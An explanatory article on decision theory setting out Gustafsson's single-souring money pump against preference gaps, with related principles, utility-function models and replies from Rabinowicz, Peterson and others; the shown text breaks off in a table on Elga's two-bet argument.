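# The single-souring money pump and related arguments against preference gaps

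## Preference gaps, indifference and soured options

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences, a money-pump argument aims to show that some pattern of preferences is irrational. It describes a series of offers that would lead an agent with that pattern to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though the agent knew from the start which offers were coming. The usual target is a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The single-souring money pump targets preference gaps, which are less obviously irrational. An agent has a preference gap between two options when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

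Expected Utility Theory, the standard theory of rational choice, forbids preference gaps. It ranks options by their probability-weighted average utility, and its first axiom, Completeness, requires that for any two options at least one is at least as preferred as the other. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) calls Completeness neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the axiom with a series of money pumps that starts from the single-souring one.

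### Four ways to compare two options

Gustafsson takes one relation as basic. "X ≿ Y" means that X is at least as preferred as Y. Three further relations follow by definition:

- X ≻ Y, a strict preference for X: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- X ∼ Y, indifference: X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X both hold.
- X ∥ Y, a preference gap (his term is "preferential gap"): neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X holds.

For any two options X and Y, then, exactly one of these holds: X ≻ Y, Y ≻ X, X ∼ Y or X ∥ Y. Completeness rules out X ∥ Y.

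His first example is a choice between an apple and an orange. Someone may find their qualities so different that she cannot compare them, and so neither prefers one nor values them equally. Since most people pick a piece of fruit without much trouble, this can look like indifference. A harder case, which goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is the choice between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law. Here it seems reasonable to withhold the judgement that either career is at least as preferred as the other. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, distinguishes two readings of the case. The person's preferences may be incomplete, or they may be indeterminate, meaning that she has a complete ranking but nothing settles which one it is. He argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences,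 and works if it permits indeterminate ones while still requiring completeness. A preference gap, as defined above, is a case of incompleteness.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, use the choice between a career in law and one in poetry to explain how a preference gap could arise. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. The person choosing cares about both pay and fulfillment but has no precise rate at which she would trade one for the other, so the considerations in favor of each career don't settle which she prefers.

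A preference gap also differs from never having considered a pair of options. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, object to Completeness partly on the ground that there are infinitely many possible outcomes and no finite mind could hold a coherent preference over all of them. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to arrive at a certain mental ranking if one were to compare the two options. A pocket calculator can add numbers with a fairly small procedure, without storing the sum of every pair, and Completeness understood this way is no less feasible. This seems a fair reply to the worry about finite minds, but it doesn't remove the clarinettist's gap, since she has compared her options and arrived at no ranking.

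### The souring test

Indifference and preference gaps are both symmetrical, and in both cases the agent prefers neither option. They differ in how they respond to a small change in one of the options. Gustafsson calls X− a *souring* of X if it is just like X except that it is certainly worse in some dimension the agent cares about. A *sweetening*, X+, is just like X except that it is certainly better in some such dimension. Money is the most convenient dimension to use, but any dimension the agent cares about will do. A fee cannot sour an option for an agent that does not care about money.

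If someone is exactly indifferent between two options, the slightest souring of one should make her prefer the other, whereas if she has a preference gap, she may still have no preference after a slight souring. Bales and colleagues give an example in which a flood is about to reach your mother and an avalanche is about to reach your father. You can save only one of them, and you have no preference about which. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not to relatives of avalanche victims. Saving your father with counselling is better than saving him without it, so if the two rescues had been equally good, the counselling would break the tie and you would be rationally required to save your father. That conclusion is implausible for at least some people. Bales and colleagues also describe someone who has no preference between a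 picnic and bowling, and still has none after the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents.

In another case, which Gustafsson takes from the economist Robert Aumann, you prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when the chance of coffee is high, and prefer the lottery when that chance is low. There need be no exact probability at which your preference flips. You may instead have a preference gap over a range of probabilities, and a small change within that range leaves the gap in place.

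Without some difference of this kind, the distinction between gaps and indifference would have no practical content. Take an agent whose preferences satisfy Expected Utility Theory and replace every one of its indifferences with a gap. The agent now violates Completeness throughout. Yet, Gustafsson points out, its new preferences are no more exploitable than the old ones: wherever it was free to take either option it still is, and wherever it had a strict preference it still has one. A money pump could find nothing to work on. He therefore builds the difference into the notion of a gap, by way of this principle:

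**Weak Insensitivity to Souring.** If X ∥ Y, then there is either a souring X− such that X ≻ X− and X− ∥ Y, or a souring Y− such that Y ≻ Y− and Y− ∥ X.

By stipulation, at least one of the two options in a preference gap can get a little worse without closing the gap. If every souring of either option closed an apparent gap, Gustafsson would treat the pair as a case of indifference, which would not weaken his argument.

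The next principle is different, because it makes a claim about rationality that one could deny:

**Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity.** If X ∥ Y, and some souring X− satisfies X ≻ X− and X− ∥ Y, then some souring Y− satisfies Y ≻ Y− and Y− ∥ X.

The support for it is brief. A gap reflects some perplexity about how the two options compare, and if this perplexity can swallow a souring on one side, it should plausibly be able to swallow one on the other. Together the two principles yield a third:

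**Strong Insensitivity to Souring.** If X ∥ Y, then some souring X− is such that X ≻ X− and X− ∥ Y.

By Weak Insensitivity, the gap survives a souring of X or a souring of Y. If it survives a souring of X, the principle follows immediately. If it survives a souring of Y, then Symmetry, with the roles of the two options exchanged, implies that it also survives a souring of X. Since a gap between X and Y is also a gap between Y and X, the principle covers both options, so an exploiter can sour whichever one suits the scheme.

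One might object that some options have no sourings. Suppose you cannot compare existing with never having existed, and so have a preference gap between the two. A life can always be made slightly worse. Symmetry would also require a slightly worse version of never having existed, but it is unclear what that would be. Gustafsson replies by restricting both Expected Utility Theory and the Symmetry principle to options whose outcomes could be outcomes of some decision problem you might face. This is enough for his purposes, since nobody can offer you a trade that ends in your never having existed. But his case for Completeness then does not rule out gaps of this kind.

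A related worry is that if someone cares only about things that come in whole units, such as coins, even the smallest available loss might remove the preference gap. Gustafsson's remedy is to replace X− with a lottery that gives the agent X− with some probability and X otherwise. The exploiter then collects only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

### What small changes can prove

Philosophers have more often run the test in the opposite direction. They begin with someone who has no preference between X and Y, observe that a slightly improved X is still not preferable to Y for that person, and conclude that she was never indifferent in the first place. This is the small-improvement argument for the existence of gaps. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out exactly what it takes for the inference to be valid. They treat it as one of three,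 since the small change to X can be an improvement, a deterioration or a neutral variant that leaves the agent indifferent. Each version turns out to be valid if and only if the agent's ranking of the three options involved satisfies one particular fragment of transitivity:

| Small change to X | What the inference to X ∥ Y needs |
|---|---|
| Improvement, X+ | If X+ ≻ X and X ∼ Y, then X+ ≻ Y |
| Deterioration, X− | If Y ∼ X and X ≻ X−, then Y ≻ X− |
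| Neutral variant, X* | If X* ∼ X and X ∼ Y, then X* ∼ Y |

The souring test is the second row. Its condition is that a souring always breaks indifference, which the test takes for granted. Someone who rejects this condition can describe the agent as indifferent between A and B, indifferent between A− and B, and preferring A to A−. That ranking is complete and contains no cycle of strict preferences, though it is not transitive. Van Hees and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that the agent is in one of these situations can never rule out a description of this sort. They also examine the weaker conclusion that there is a gap somewhere among the three options. This conclusion requires the agent's ranking to satisfy Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura: if a chain of "at least as preferred" steps leads from X to Y, the agent does not strictly prefer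 Y to X.

So insensitivity to souring is evidence of a gap only for someone who already accepts some transitivity. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) goes further, claiming that the argument gives no reason to abandon Completeness unless one has a prior reason to keep Transitivity, and that one can equally well run it in reverse, against Transitivity. Bales and colleagues avoid the issue by definition, counting two things as equal in value only if neither is better and whatever is better or worse than one is likewise better or worse than the other. Gustafsson considers this route but does not adopt the preferential version, because he means to argue for Transitivity later and does not want to make it true by definition.

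This matters less for the money pumps than one might expect. Gustafsson starts with an agent that has a gap and asks what follows, rather than inferring the gap from the test. The agent in the alternative description, which is indifferent where the other has gaps, would also face the single-souring pump on much the same terms, since it too prefers A to A− and does not prefer B to A−.

Van Hees and colleagues also argue that agents with preference gaps are safe from money pumps if their preferences are Suzumura consistent, because Suzumura consistency excludes every cycle that contains a strict preference. But an agent with A ≻ A−, A− ∥ B and A ∥ B is Suzumura consistent, since its only strict preference is for A over A−, and no chain of preference or indifference leads back from A− to A. These are exactly the preferences that the single-souring pump is meant to exploit. The argument therefore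 works for pumps built on cycles of preference and indifference, but leaves open whether pumps built on gaps can succeed.

### A model with two utility functions

A simple model of such preferences gives the agent two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, each of which assigns a number to every option. In a choice of career, for example, u₁ might put more weight on income and u₂ more on fulfilment, while the agent is undecided between the two weightings. The agent prefers X to Y only if neither function ranks X lower and at least one ranks it higher. It is indifferent only if both functions give the two options the same number. If one function ranks X higher and the other ranks Y higher, the agent has a preference gap.

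Let A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10), where the first number is u₁ and the second is u₂. Each souring subtracts 1 from both numbers, like a small fee that counts as a loss on both ways of weighing the options.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| A− | 9 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| B− | −1 | 9 |

A scores higher than A− on both functions, so A ≻ A−. The functions rank A and B in opposite orders (10 to 0 on the first, 0 to 10 on the second), so A ∥ B. They also rank A− and B in opposite orders (9 to 0 on the first, −1 to 10 on the second), so A− ∥ B. The same comparisons show that B ≻ B− and B− ∥ A.

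Enough souring closes the gap. Soured nine times, A is (1, −9), which still beats B on the first function, so the gap remains. Soured a tenth time, A is (0, −10), which is no better than B on the first function and worse on the second, so the agent prefers B. This is why the insensitivity principles refer only to *some* souring.

A single utility function cannot represent these preferences if it represents a lack of preference by equal numbers. It would have to give A, B and A− the same number, although the agent prefers A to A−. *Why Not Subagents?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No assignment of one number to each topping fits these preferences. The post adds that a utility function can represent incomplete preferences without this pattern. This agrees with Gustafsson's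 decision to treat a gap as indifference if any souring would break it.

Gustafsson discusses a model similar to the two-function model, suggested by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, that uses orderings instead of numbers. The agent is undecided between two complete orderings and has a preference only where they agree. One ranks B above A above A−, as u₂ does, and the other ranks A above A− above B, as u₁ does.

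The model supports Gustafsson's principles better than the bare definition of a gap does. If the functions rank X and Y in opposite orders, each option scores higher than the other on some function by a positive margin, and souring it by less than that margin leaves it higher on that function. Symmetry therefore follows from the model if small enough sourings exist, whereas for gaps in general it depends on the remark about perplexity. The model's preferences are also transitive, which is a stronger condition than the money-pump argument for Completeness needs.

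### Decision trees, foresight and exploitation

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first money pump in 1955. In Gustafsson's retelling, a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A). He prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But he prefers C to A, because the extra salary outweighs the lower rank. A dean charges him $20 each time to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The candidate ends up with his original offer and is $60 poorer.

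A decision tree can represent such a series of offers. Each node is a point where the agent has to choose, the branches leaving it are the options at that point, and every path ends in something the agent finally holds. If the agent refuses every offer, it ends up with its walk-away option, which for the candidate is contract A.

An agent's choices in a tree depend on how it reasons. An agent using *myopic choice* treats each offer as if it were the last, which is how the candidate loses his money. An agent using *backward induction* predicts what it would choose at the final node, uses that prediction to choose at the node before, and works back to the first in the same way. Suppose the candidate can trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A−, and only the last trade costs anything. He prefers A− to B and C to A−. At the last node he would take A−. Accepting at the second node would therefore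 lead to A−, while refusing would leave him with C, so he would refuse. The first node is then a choice between A and C, so he trades for C, stops there, and pays nothing.

Foresight defeats this scheme but not every scheme. Suppose the exploiter first offers A− in exchange for A. If the candidate refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and if he refuses again, C for A. The candidate would accept C at the last node, so at the second he would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first he is therefore choosing between A− and B, and he takes A−. His careful planning has led him to pay for A when he could have kept it by refusing all three offers.

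Gustafsson calls the result irrational by appeal to the **Principle of Unexploitability**: it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. His full statement compares two plans, where a plan specifies what to choose at each node one may reach while following it. One plan refuses all the exploiter's offers and leads to X. The other leads to X−, a souring of X that the agent likes less. It is irrational to follow the second plan if both plans are available to the agent, the first is its only way of walking away, and it knows which decision problem it faces. An agent that starts with A and ends with B− has not violated the principle, even if the tree also contained a path to B, because the agent never had B to keep.

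Unexploitability concerns how an agent acts in a particular decision tree. To draw a conclusion about the agent's preferences, Gustafsson needs a second principle, the **Principle of Preferential Invulnerability**: if there is a possible situation in which a combination of preferences forces the agent to violate a requirement of rationality, then rationality rules out that combination in every situation. The idea is that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational should not depend on which offers it happens to receive. The preferences therefore can't be defended on the grounds that the agent is unlikely ever to meet an exploiter. However, the principle applies only if the situation is possible and the preferences *force* the violation.

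The candidate with cyclic preferences can predict his later choices from his preferences, since at each node of the second scheme he strictly prefers one of the things he can expect to end up with. An agent with a preference gap may be unable to do this. When it has to choose between A− and B, its preferences rule out neither option, so it cannot use backward induction to predict which one it will take. Francis and Gustafsson accept that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic ones.

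## The single-souring money pump step by step

The single-souring money pump brings an agent to a choice of this kind with just two offers. The agent starts with A, and the exploiter has B. The agent has a preference gap between A and B, and it still has one after a souring of A:

A ≻ A−, A ∥ B, A− ∥ B

A could be a place at a law firm, B a seat in an orchestra, and A− the same place at the law firm minus a small fee. The agent knows from the start which offers are coming. The decision tree has two nodes:

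- **Node 1.** The agent either keeps A, which ends the tree, or trades A for B and goes on to node 2.
- **Node 2.** The agent either keeps B or trades B for A−. The tree ends in both cases.

An agent that refuses the first offer keeps A for free, so A is the walk-away option. If it accepts, it can get A back only in the soured form.

### The three endings

In the model with two utility functions, each ending has a pair of scores, with u₁ leaning towards income and u₂ towards fulfilment.

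| Choices | Ending | u₁ | u₂ | Is another ending better on both functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at node 1 | A | 10 | 0 | No |
| Trade, then refuse | B | 0 | 10 | No |
| Trade twice | A− | 9 | −1 | Yes, A |

An agent that ends with B has given up 10 on u₁ and gained 10 on u₂. It does not prefer either of the other endings to B, so it has nothing to regret. A− is 9 higher than B on u₁ and 11 lower on u₂, so an agent that ends with A− has no preference between those two either. But A− is 1 lower than A on both functions. However the agent weighs income against fulfilment, it would have done better to refuse at node 1, and refusing was free. A− is therefore the only ending that violates the Principle of Unexploitability.

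Yet neither trade goes against the agent's preferences. The first swaps A for B and the second swaps B for A−, and each time the agent has a preference gap between the two options. Its preference for A over A− could have protected it, but it never chooses between those two, because A is no longer available when A− is offered.

### The same tree without a gap

The tree is harmless to an agent that is indifferent between A and B. Suppose A and B both score (5, 5) on the two functions, and the fee lowers A− to (4, 4). At node 1 the agent can keep A or trade it. If it trades, it must then choose between B and A−. It strictly prefers B, so it never takes A−, even without foresight.

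An agent with a strict preference between A and B is also safe if its preferences are transitive. The table shows what each kind of agent might do if it treats every offer as the last one.

| Attitude to A and B | Node 1 | Node 2 | Possible endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B | Keeps A | Not reached | A |
| B ≻ A | Trades | Keeps B | B |
| A ∼ B | Either | Keeps B | A or B |
| A ∥ B | Either | Either | A, B or A− |

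The result for the indifferent agent holds only if a souring breaks its indifference.

### Why looking ahead does not settle the first choice

An agent with a preference gap cannot predict its choice at node 2, so backward induction leaves it comparing A with "B or A−" at node 1. Gustafsson remarks that it is unclear how an agent should take such an open choice into account. The agent does not prefer A to B, one of the two possible results, so the first trade does not seem irrational. Taking A− over B at node 2 does not seem irrational either. So it seems the agent could make both trades without being irrational, even though it would end up paying for something it could have kept for free.

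Comparing complete plans protects the agent only if it treats its plan as binding or goes on counting A among its options after giving it up. Gustafsson describes a way of comparing plans that he calls *naive choice*. At each node, the agent works out which of the prospects still available would be worth choosing from the whole set, and starts on a plan that leads to one of them, without asking whether it will later depart from the plan. At node 1 of the single-souring tree, the available prospects are A, B and A−. A naive chooser discards A−, because it prefers A, and may adopt the plan of trading once and keeping B. At node 2, only B and A− are still available. The agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may drop its plan and take A−.

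### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

Money pumps differ in how much the agent's rationality commits it to the loss. Gustafsson uses four terms:

- In a *forcing* pump, rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploiter at every step.
- In a *permitting* pump, rationality permits it to go along at every step.
- In a *non-prohibiting* pump, going along is not irrational at any step.
- A *non-forcing* pump is a non-prohibiting pump with at least one step that rationality does not require.

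The money pump against cyclic preferences that starts with an offer of A− is forcing, because the agent strictly prefers A− to what it would end up with if it refused.

Gustafsson's example of a pump that is permitting but not forcing involves a naive chooser with cyclic preferences over cups of coffee. She prefers one lump of sugar (A) to two (B), two lumps to three (C), and three lumps to one. An exploiter offers her C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. Because of the cycle, for every available prospect there is another she prefers, so discarding every option that is less preferred than another would leave her with none. She instead uses a weaker rule, which discards an option only if some rival is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. This rules out only A−, because she prefers A both to A− and to B, the only option she ranks below A−. She may therefore refuse the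 first trade and keep A, but she may also accept the first two trades to get B. If she does, she will then trade B for A−, because she prefers A− to B and A is no longer available to rule A− out.

The single-souring pump is also non-forcing, since the agent can refuse to trade at either node without being irrational. This makes it a poor scheme for an exploiter. If the agent refuses the first trade, the exploiter gets nothing. If the agent makes both trades, the exploiter gets B back and collects the fee. If the agent makes only the first trade, the exploiter has swapped B for A, which may not be in the exploiter's interest and is not against the agent's interest.

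The more serious problem is that nothing in this tree forces the agent to take A−, and the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability applies only where preferences force a violation. Gustafsson also acknowledges that a further requirement compatible with the agent's preferences might block a non-forcing pump. A rule against taking A− at node 2 would be such a requirement, because the agent does not prefer A− to B and so can obey without acting against its preferences. In a forcing pump, the agent could follow a rule to refuse only by doing something its preferences make irrational. To show that preference gaps are irrational, Gustafsson therefore needs a forcing pump, which he calls the Precaution Money Pump.

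Gustafsson credits the distinction between forcing and non-forcing pumps to a 2010 paper he wrote with Nicolas Espinoza. That paper criticized the small-improvement argument, which has two main premises. The first is that a rational person can lack a preference between X and Y and still lack one after X improves. The second is that a rational person who was indifferent between X and Y would stop being indifferent after the improvement. Gustafsson and Espinoza claimed that these premises conflict. *Essays on value, preference and freedom*, a thesis, says that there may be reasons to believe each premise, but that these reasons conflict in such a way that they give no reason to believe both.

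The single-souring tree illustrates how this could happen. Suppose we accept the premise about indifference because a person whose indifference survives a souring could move from A to A− in two trades. A person with a preference gap could make the same two trades. If the possibility of loss counts against that kind of indifference, it should also count against the gap, which would cast doubt on the other premise. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that modifying one of the premises can avoid the conflict. A defender of preference gaps can also reply that a non-forcing pump is weak evidence in both cases, but would then give up one possible reason to think that a souring must break indifference.

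### Permitted, or merely not irrational

Whether the single-souring pump is also a permitting pump depends on what rationality permits when there is a gap. The natural answer is that it permits either option. Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, includes this answer in the central premise of his own money pump. The premise is that value guides choice, in the sense that one may not choose the less valuable of two things but may choose either if they are equally valuable or "on a par". Parity is the philosopher Ruth Chang's name for a relation between things that are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.

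Gustafsson doubts that permission extends to gaps. He takes permission as his starting point and defines two other statuses from it:

- Choosing X is *required* if rationality permits choosing X and does not permit not choosing it.
- Choosing X is *irrational* if rationality permits not choosing X and does not permit choosing it.

If an agent prefers X to Y, rationality permits only X, so X is required and Y is irrational. If the agent is indifferent, rationality permits both, and neither is required or irrational. If there is a preference gap, Gustafsson thinks that rationality permits neither. Neither option is irrational, however, because by his definition an option is irrational only if rationality permits the other. The agent can therefore take either one without doing anything irrational. This differs from the ordinary understanding, on which whatever is not permitted is prohibited.

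In Gustafsson's usage, then, the single-souring pump is non-prohibiting but not permitting, because rationality does not permit the agent to take A− at node 2. Peterson's premise implies that rationality does permit this. The disagreement does not affect the pump, which requires only that neither option at node 2 is irrational, and both philosophers accept that. It also does not matter whether the agent really chooses between the options. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser argued in 1977 that a person with no preference between two things can only *pick* one, not choose it. Gustafsson counts picking as choosing, because an agent who picks A− ends up just as badly off as one who chooses it.

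### A coin-flipping agent

An agent's expected loss depends on how it chooses when it faces a preference gap, and its preferences don't determine that choice. One comment in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent that reliably takes the better of two versions of the same thing but chooses at random when it has no preference. The arithmetic below is illustrative and assumes a myopic agent that flips a fair coin whenever it faces a gap.

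Half the time the agent keeps A at node 1. Otherwise it trades for B and flips again at node 2. In a single round its chances are:

- A: 1/2
- B: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
- A−: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Now suppose the exploiter runs ten rounds. When the agent begins a round with its version of A, the exploiter offers B and then a soured A. When the agent begins with B, the exploiter offers A and then a soured B. The second kind of round works only if the gap also survives a souring of B, which Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity guarantees. The agent has already paid the fees from earlier rounds whichever option it takes next, so they lower both options' scores by the same amount and do not close the gap.

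The chance of a souring is therefore one in four in every round. The agent gets through all ten without one with probability 0.75¹⁰, about 0.056, so the chance of at least one souring is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94,

or about 94%. On average it pays 2.5 fees.

If the ten rounds count as a single decision problem, only some of these losses violate the Principle of Unexploitability. The agent started with A, so it violates the principle only if it finishes with a soured A, which happens about 47% of the time. It finishes with a soured B about as often, and in that case it has paid for something it could have had for free but did not have at the start.

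The high figure comes as much from choosing by coin flip as from the preference gap. An agent that accepts each trade with a probability of one in ten has a 1% chance of a souring per round, and about a 10% chance of at least one over ten rounds. An agent that always keeps what it has when it faces a gap never ends up with the soured option. All of these agents could have the same preferences.

### From Raz's mark to Peterson's pump

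The preference structure behind the pump was described before the pump itself. In the mid-1980s Joseph Raz proposed a "mark of incommensurability", by which two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. If "better" is read as "preferred", A− and B fit this description, with A as the third option, because A is preferred to A− but not to B. Raz was writing about value, and Gustafsson compares the mark with his own principle of Weak Insensitivity to Souring, which concerns preference. Gustafsson credits the two-node tree to Chang, who published it in 1997.

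Ten years later Peterson argued that an agent who accepts a few plausible premises can be exploited if some things are on a par. He used the same argument against the view that value is "clumpy", meaning that things can belong to the same clump of value without being equal in the ordinary sense. In a note, he assumed that nothing belongs to more than one clump, since a money pump would otherwise be trivial to construct. If B could share one clump with A and another with A−, the two trades of the single-souring pump would be available.

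Peterson argues that it must be permissible to accept the first trade. Gustafsson objects that this argument tacitly assumes myopic choice. If A and B are on a par, Peterson's premise permits either of them *in a choice between A and B*. At node 1, however, the agent chooses between A and a further choice between B and A−. Only an agent that treats the first offer as the last can apply the premise there directly. An agent with foresight sees that accepting the trade could also lead to A−, and the premise does not imply that taking this risk is permissible.

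An exploiter could get around the agent's foresight by keeping the second offer secret, but the loss would prove little about the agent's preferences. Gustafsson notes that even a rational agent can lose to a better-informed exploiter. Rachael Briggs has suggested a slightly different condition, that the exploiter should behave as the agent expects, and a surprise offer violates that condition too.

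Peterson's argument for the first trade fails if the agent has foresight, but foresight doesn't show that the trade is a mistake. Suppose the coin-flipping agent knows about its coin and values a gamble at its average score on each of its utility functions. Trading at node 1 then gives it an even chance of B at (0, 10) or A− at (9, −1), for an average of (4.5, 4.5). Keeping A gives it (10, 0). Keeping A scores higher on the first function and trading scores higher on the second, so the agent has a preference gap at node 1 even after fully accounting for the risk of ending with A−. An argument against the first trade therefore needs a basis other than these averages, and Gustafsson bases his on the irrationality of making both trades.

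## From an irrational sequence to an irrational first choice

An agent that trades A for B and then B for A− has paid a fee to get back what it had, although neither trade went against its preferences. Gustafsson argues in five steps that the mistake was the first trade:

1. Making both trades is irrational (the Irrationality of Single Sourings).
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then some choice in the sequence is irrational (the Principle of Rational Decomposition).
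3. The second choice is not irrational, because only B and A− are still open at node 2 and the agent does not prefer B to A− (Decision-Tree Separability).
4. So the first choice is irrational if the agent goes on to take A−.
5. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later (the Principle of Future-Choice Independence). So the first choice is irrational even if the agent goes on to keep B.

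The argument implies that an agent has chosen irrationally even if it trades once and keeps B, which it likes no less than A. Anyone who thinks the agent has done nothing wrong must reject one of the four premises or find fault with the agent's beliefs or preferences.

### Why making both trades is irrational

In the single-souring tree A is the walk-away option, so step 1 follows from the Principle of Unexploitability. Gustafsson states a more general premise, for which he cites work that the philosopher John Broome published in 1999 and 2000:

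**The Irrationality of Single Sourings.** Suppose an agent prefers X to X−, a souring of X. At the first node, it can take X or move on to a second node, where it chooses between X− and Y. If the agent knows at the first node which decision problem it faces, it violates a requirement of rationality by moving on and then taking X−.

X can be something the agent does not already have. Suppose a law firm offers a place to a musician who plays in an orchestra. She declines, knowing that the firm will repeat the offer a week later with a small fee attached, and then accepts the second offer. Unexploitability does not apply to her, because she never had the place at the firm and so has not paid for something she could have kept. On the broader premise, her two choices are still irrational taken together. Gustafsson needs the broader premise because his main pump, the Precaution Money Pump, applies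 the resulting rule at a node where the option at risk of souring is not the walk-away option.

The broader premise is also harder to defend. Elsewhere in his book, Gustafsson denies that choosing X− when one could have had X is always a sign of irrationality. His example is an endless series of offers, each adding a little more money to A. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has gained, but if it accepts every offer, it has to give everything back and pay a fee. Wherever it stops, it could have had more, and there is nothing wrong with its preferences. Gustafsson concludes that handing an exploiter free money is a separate worry from ending up with less than one could have had. The endless case doesn't refute the premise about single sourings, which concerns a tree with only two nodes and an easy way to avoid the loss. But someone concerned only about exploitation has a reason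 to accept step 1 for the single-souring pump but not in the musician's case.

Accepting this premise doesn't commit Broome to the remaining steps, which are about where in the sequence the mistake lies.

### Whether some single choice must be irrational

**The Principle of Rational Decomposition.** If an agent's credences (degrees of belief) and preferences are not irrational, and it makes a sequence of choices that violates a requirement of rationality, then some of those choices are irrational.

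The condition about credences and preferences keeps this principle from conflicting with Unexploitability. An agent with cyclic preferences may pay for something it could have kept, even though each of its choices seems rational given those preferences. In that case the preferences are at fault at every moment the agent has them. One could similarly blame a preference gap instead of either trade, but a defender of gaps cannot do so without conceding Gustafsson's conclusion.

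Similar principles fail for choices that happen at the same time. Suppose you can press one of two buttons, both or neither. Pressing exactly one has the best outcome, pressing neither the next best, and pressing both the worst. You will in fact press neither. If we judge an act by comparing it with not doing it, pressing either button is permissible, since you won't press the other, but pressing both is not. Gustafsson replies that such cases don't arise when one choice follows the other. Once you have pressed the left button, pressing the right one leads to the worst outcome, so the second press is the mistake. He also sets aside Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who accepts money for each of many barely noticeable increases in pain and ends up worse off than he began. That puzzle depends on cyclic preferences, which Gustafsson rejects on other grounds.

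Neither reply settles the single-souring case, where the second trade doesn't lead to anything the agent likes less than the alternative. For this case Gustafsson relies on an argument about guidance. Suppose a sequence is irrational, but no choice, belief or preference during it is. Then the agent didn't violate a requirement of rationality at any moment. Agents can only choose at particular times, so it is hard to see how the prohibition on the sequence could steer the agent away from completing it. If the prohibition applies at the last node and rules out the final choice, then that choice is irrational, and Rational Decomposition holds after all. Gustafsson accepts that there can be requirements on how choices fit together over time, but he doubts that an agent could violate one of them without violating some requirement at a particular moment.

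In *Value Relations Revisited*, Rabinowicz (2012) gives up Rational Decomposition because of a counter-example in which the agent is undecided between the two orderings described earlier. The first trade is not irrational, because one ordering puts B above A. The second is not irrational either, because the other ordering puts A− above B. But both orderings put A above A−, so making both trades is irrational.

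Gustafsson objects that the example, like Peterson's argument, relies on myopic choice, because it treats the first trade as a trade for B alone. Rabinowicz has suggested an amendment in which the agent is very confident, though wrongly, that it will keep B. With the scores used earlier, it needn't even be very confident. If the agent thinks it will keep B with probability *p*, then trading has an expected score on u₂ of

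10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1,

while keeping A scores 0. Trading is therefore better on u₂ whenever *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

Gustafsson replies to the amended example by repeating the argument about guidance, that the irrationality of the sequence still never steers the agent away from completing it. This is a weak reply to someone who finds the example convincing, because it points to no flaw in the example and assumes that every requirement of rationality must be able to guide a choice at some moment. Rabinowicz's side can say that some requirements are standards for assessing what an agent has done over a period of time. However, the amended example has its own weakness, because an agent with good reason to expect that it would keep B may have been mistaken about itself rather than irrational. That doubt counts against step 1, since the premise about single sourings requires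 the agent to know the decision problem but doesn't require it to know its own later choice.

Rabinowicz's distinction between unified and disunified agents, in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014), suggests another answer to the question about guidance. A *unified* agent chooses a whole path through the decision tree at once. A *disunified* agent decides at each node separately, though it may well take into account what it expects to do later. A unified agent in the single-souring tree would compare all three paths at the start and reject the one to A−, so a norm about sequences could guide it then, whereas a disunified agent never makes that comparison.

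Rabinowicz argues that money pumps against cyclic preferences, and the sets of bets that guarantee a loss to people with incoherent beliefs, work only against disunified agents. He takes them to support the conditional advice that people should have acyclic preferences and coherent beliefs if they are going to decide things one at a time. He also grants that unified choice over time can have drawbacks or be impossible, because an agent's self-control may not reach far enough into the future. If the same holds for preference gaps, the loss in the single-souring tree results from deciding things one at a time, and it need not show that either trade was irrational.

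### Elga's two bets

There is a similar argument about beliefs. Suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Many philosophers hold that, given evidence like this, a rational person's degree of belief is a range, such as 10% to 80%, rather than an exact number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent's degrees of belief are always exact.

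His argument uses two bets on some proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The agent cares only about money, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to it. It knows that it will be offered the first bet and then, immediately afterwards, the second, and that its opinion about H will not change in between. The last two columns give the average gain at each end of the range.

| Choices | H true | H false | Average if H is 10% likely | Average if H is 80% likely |
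|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first bet only | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Accept the second bet only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
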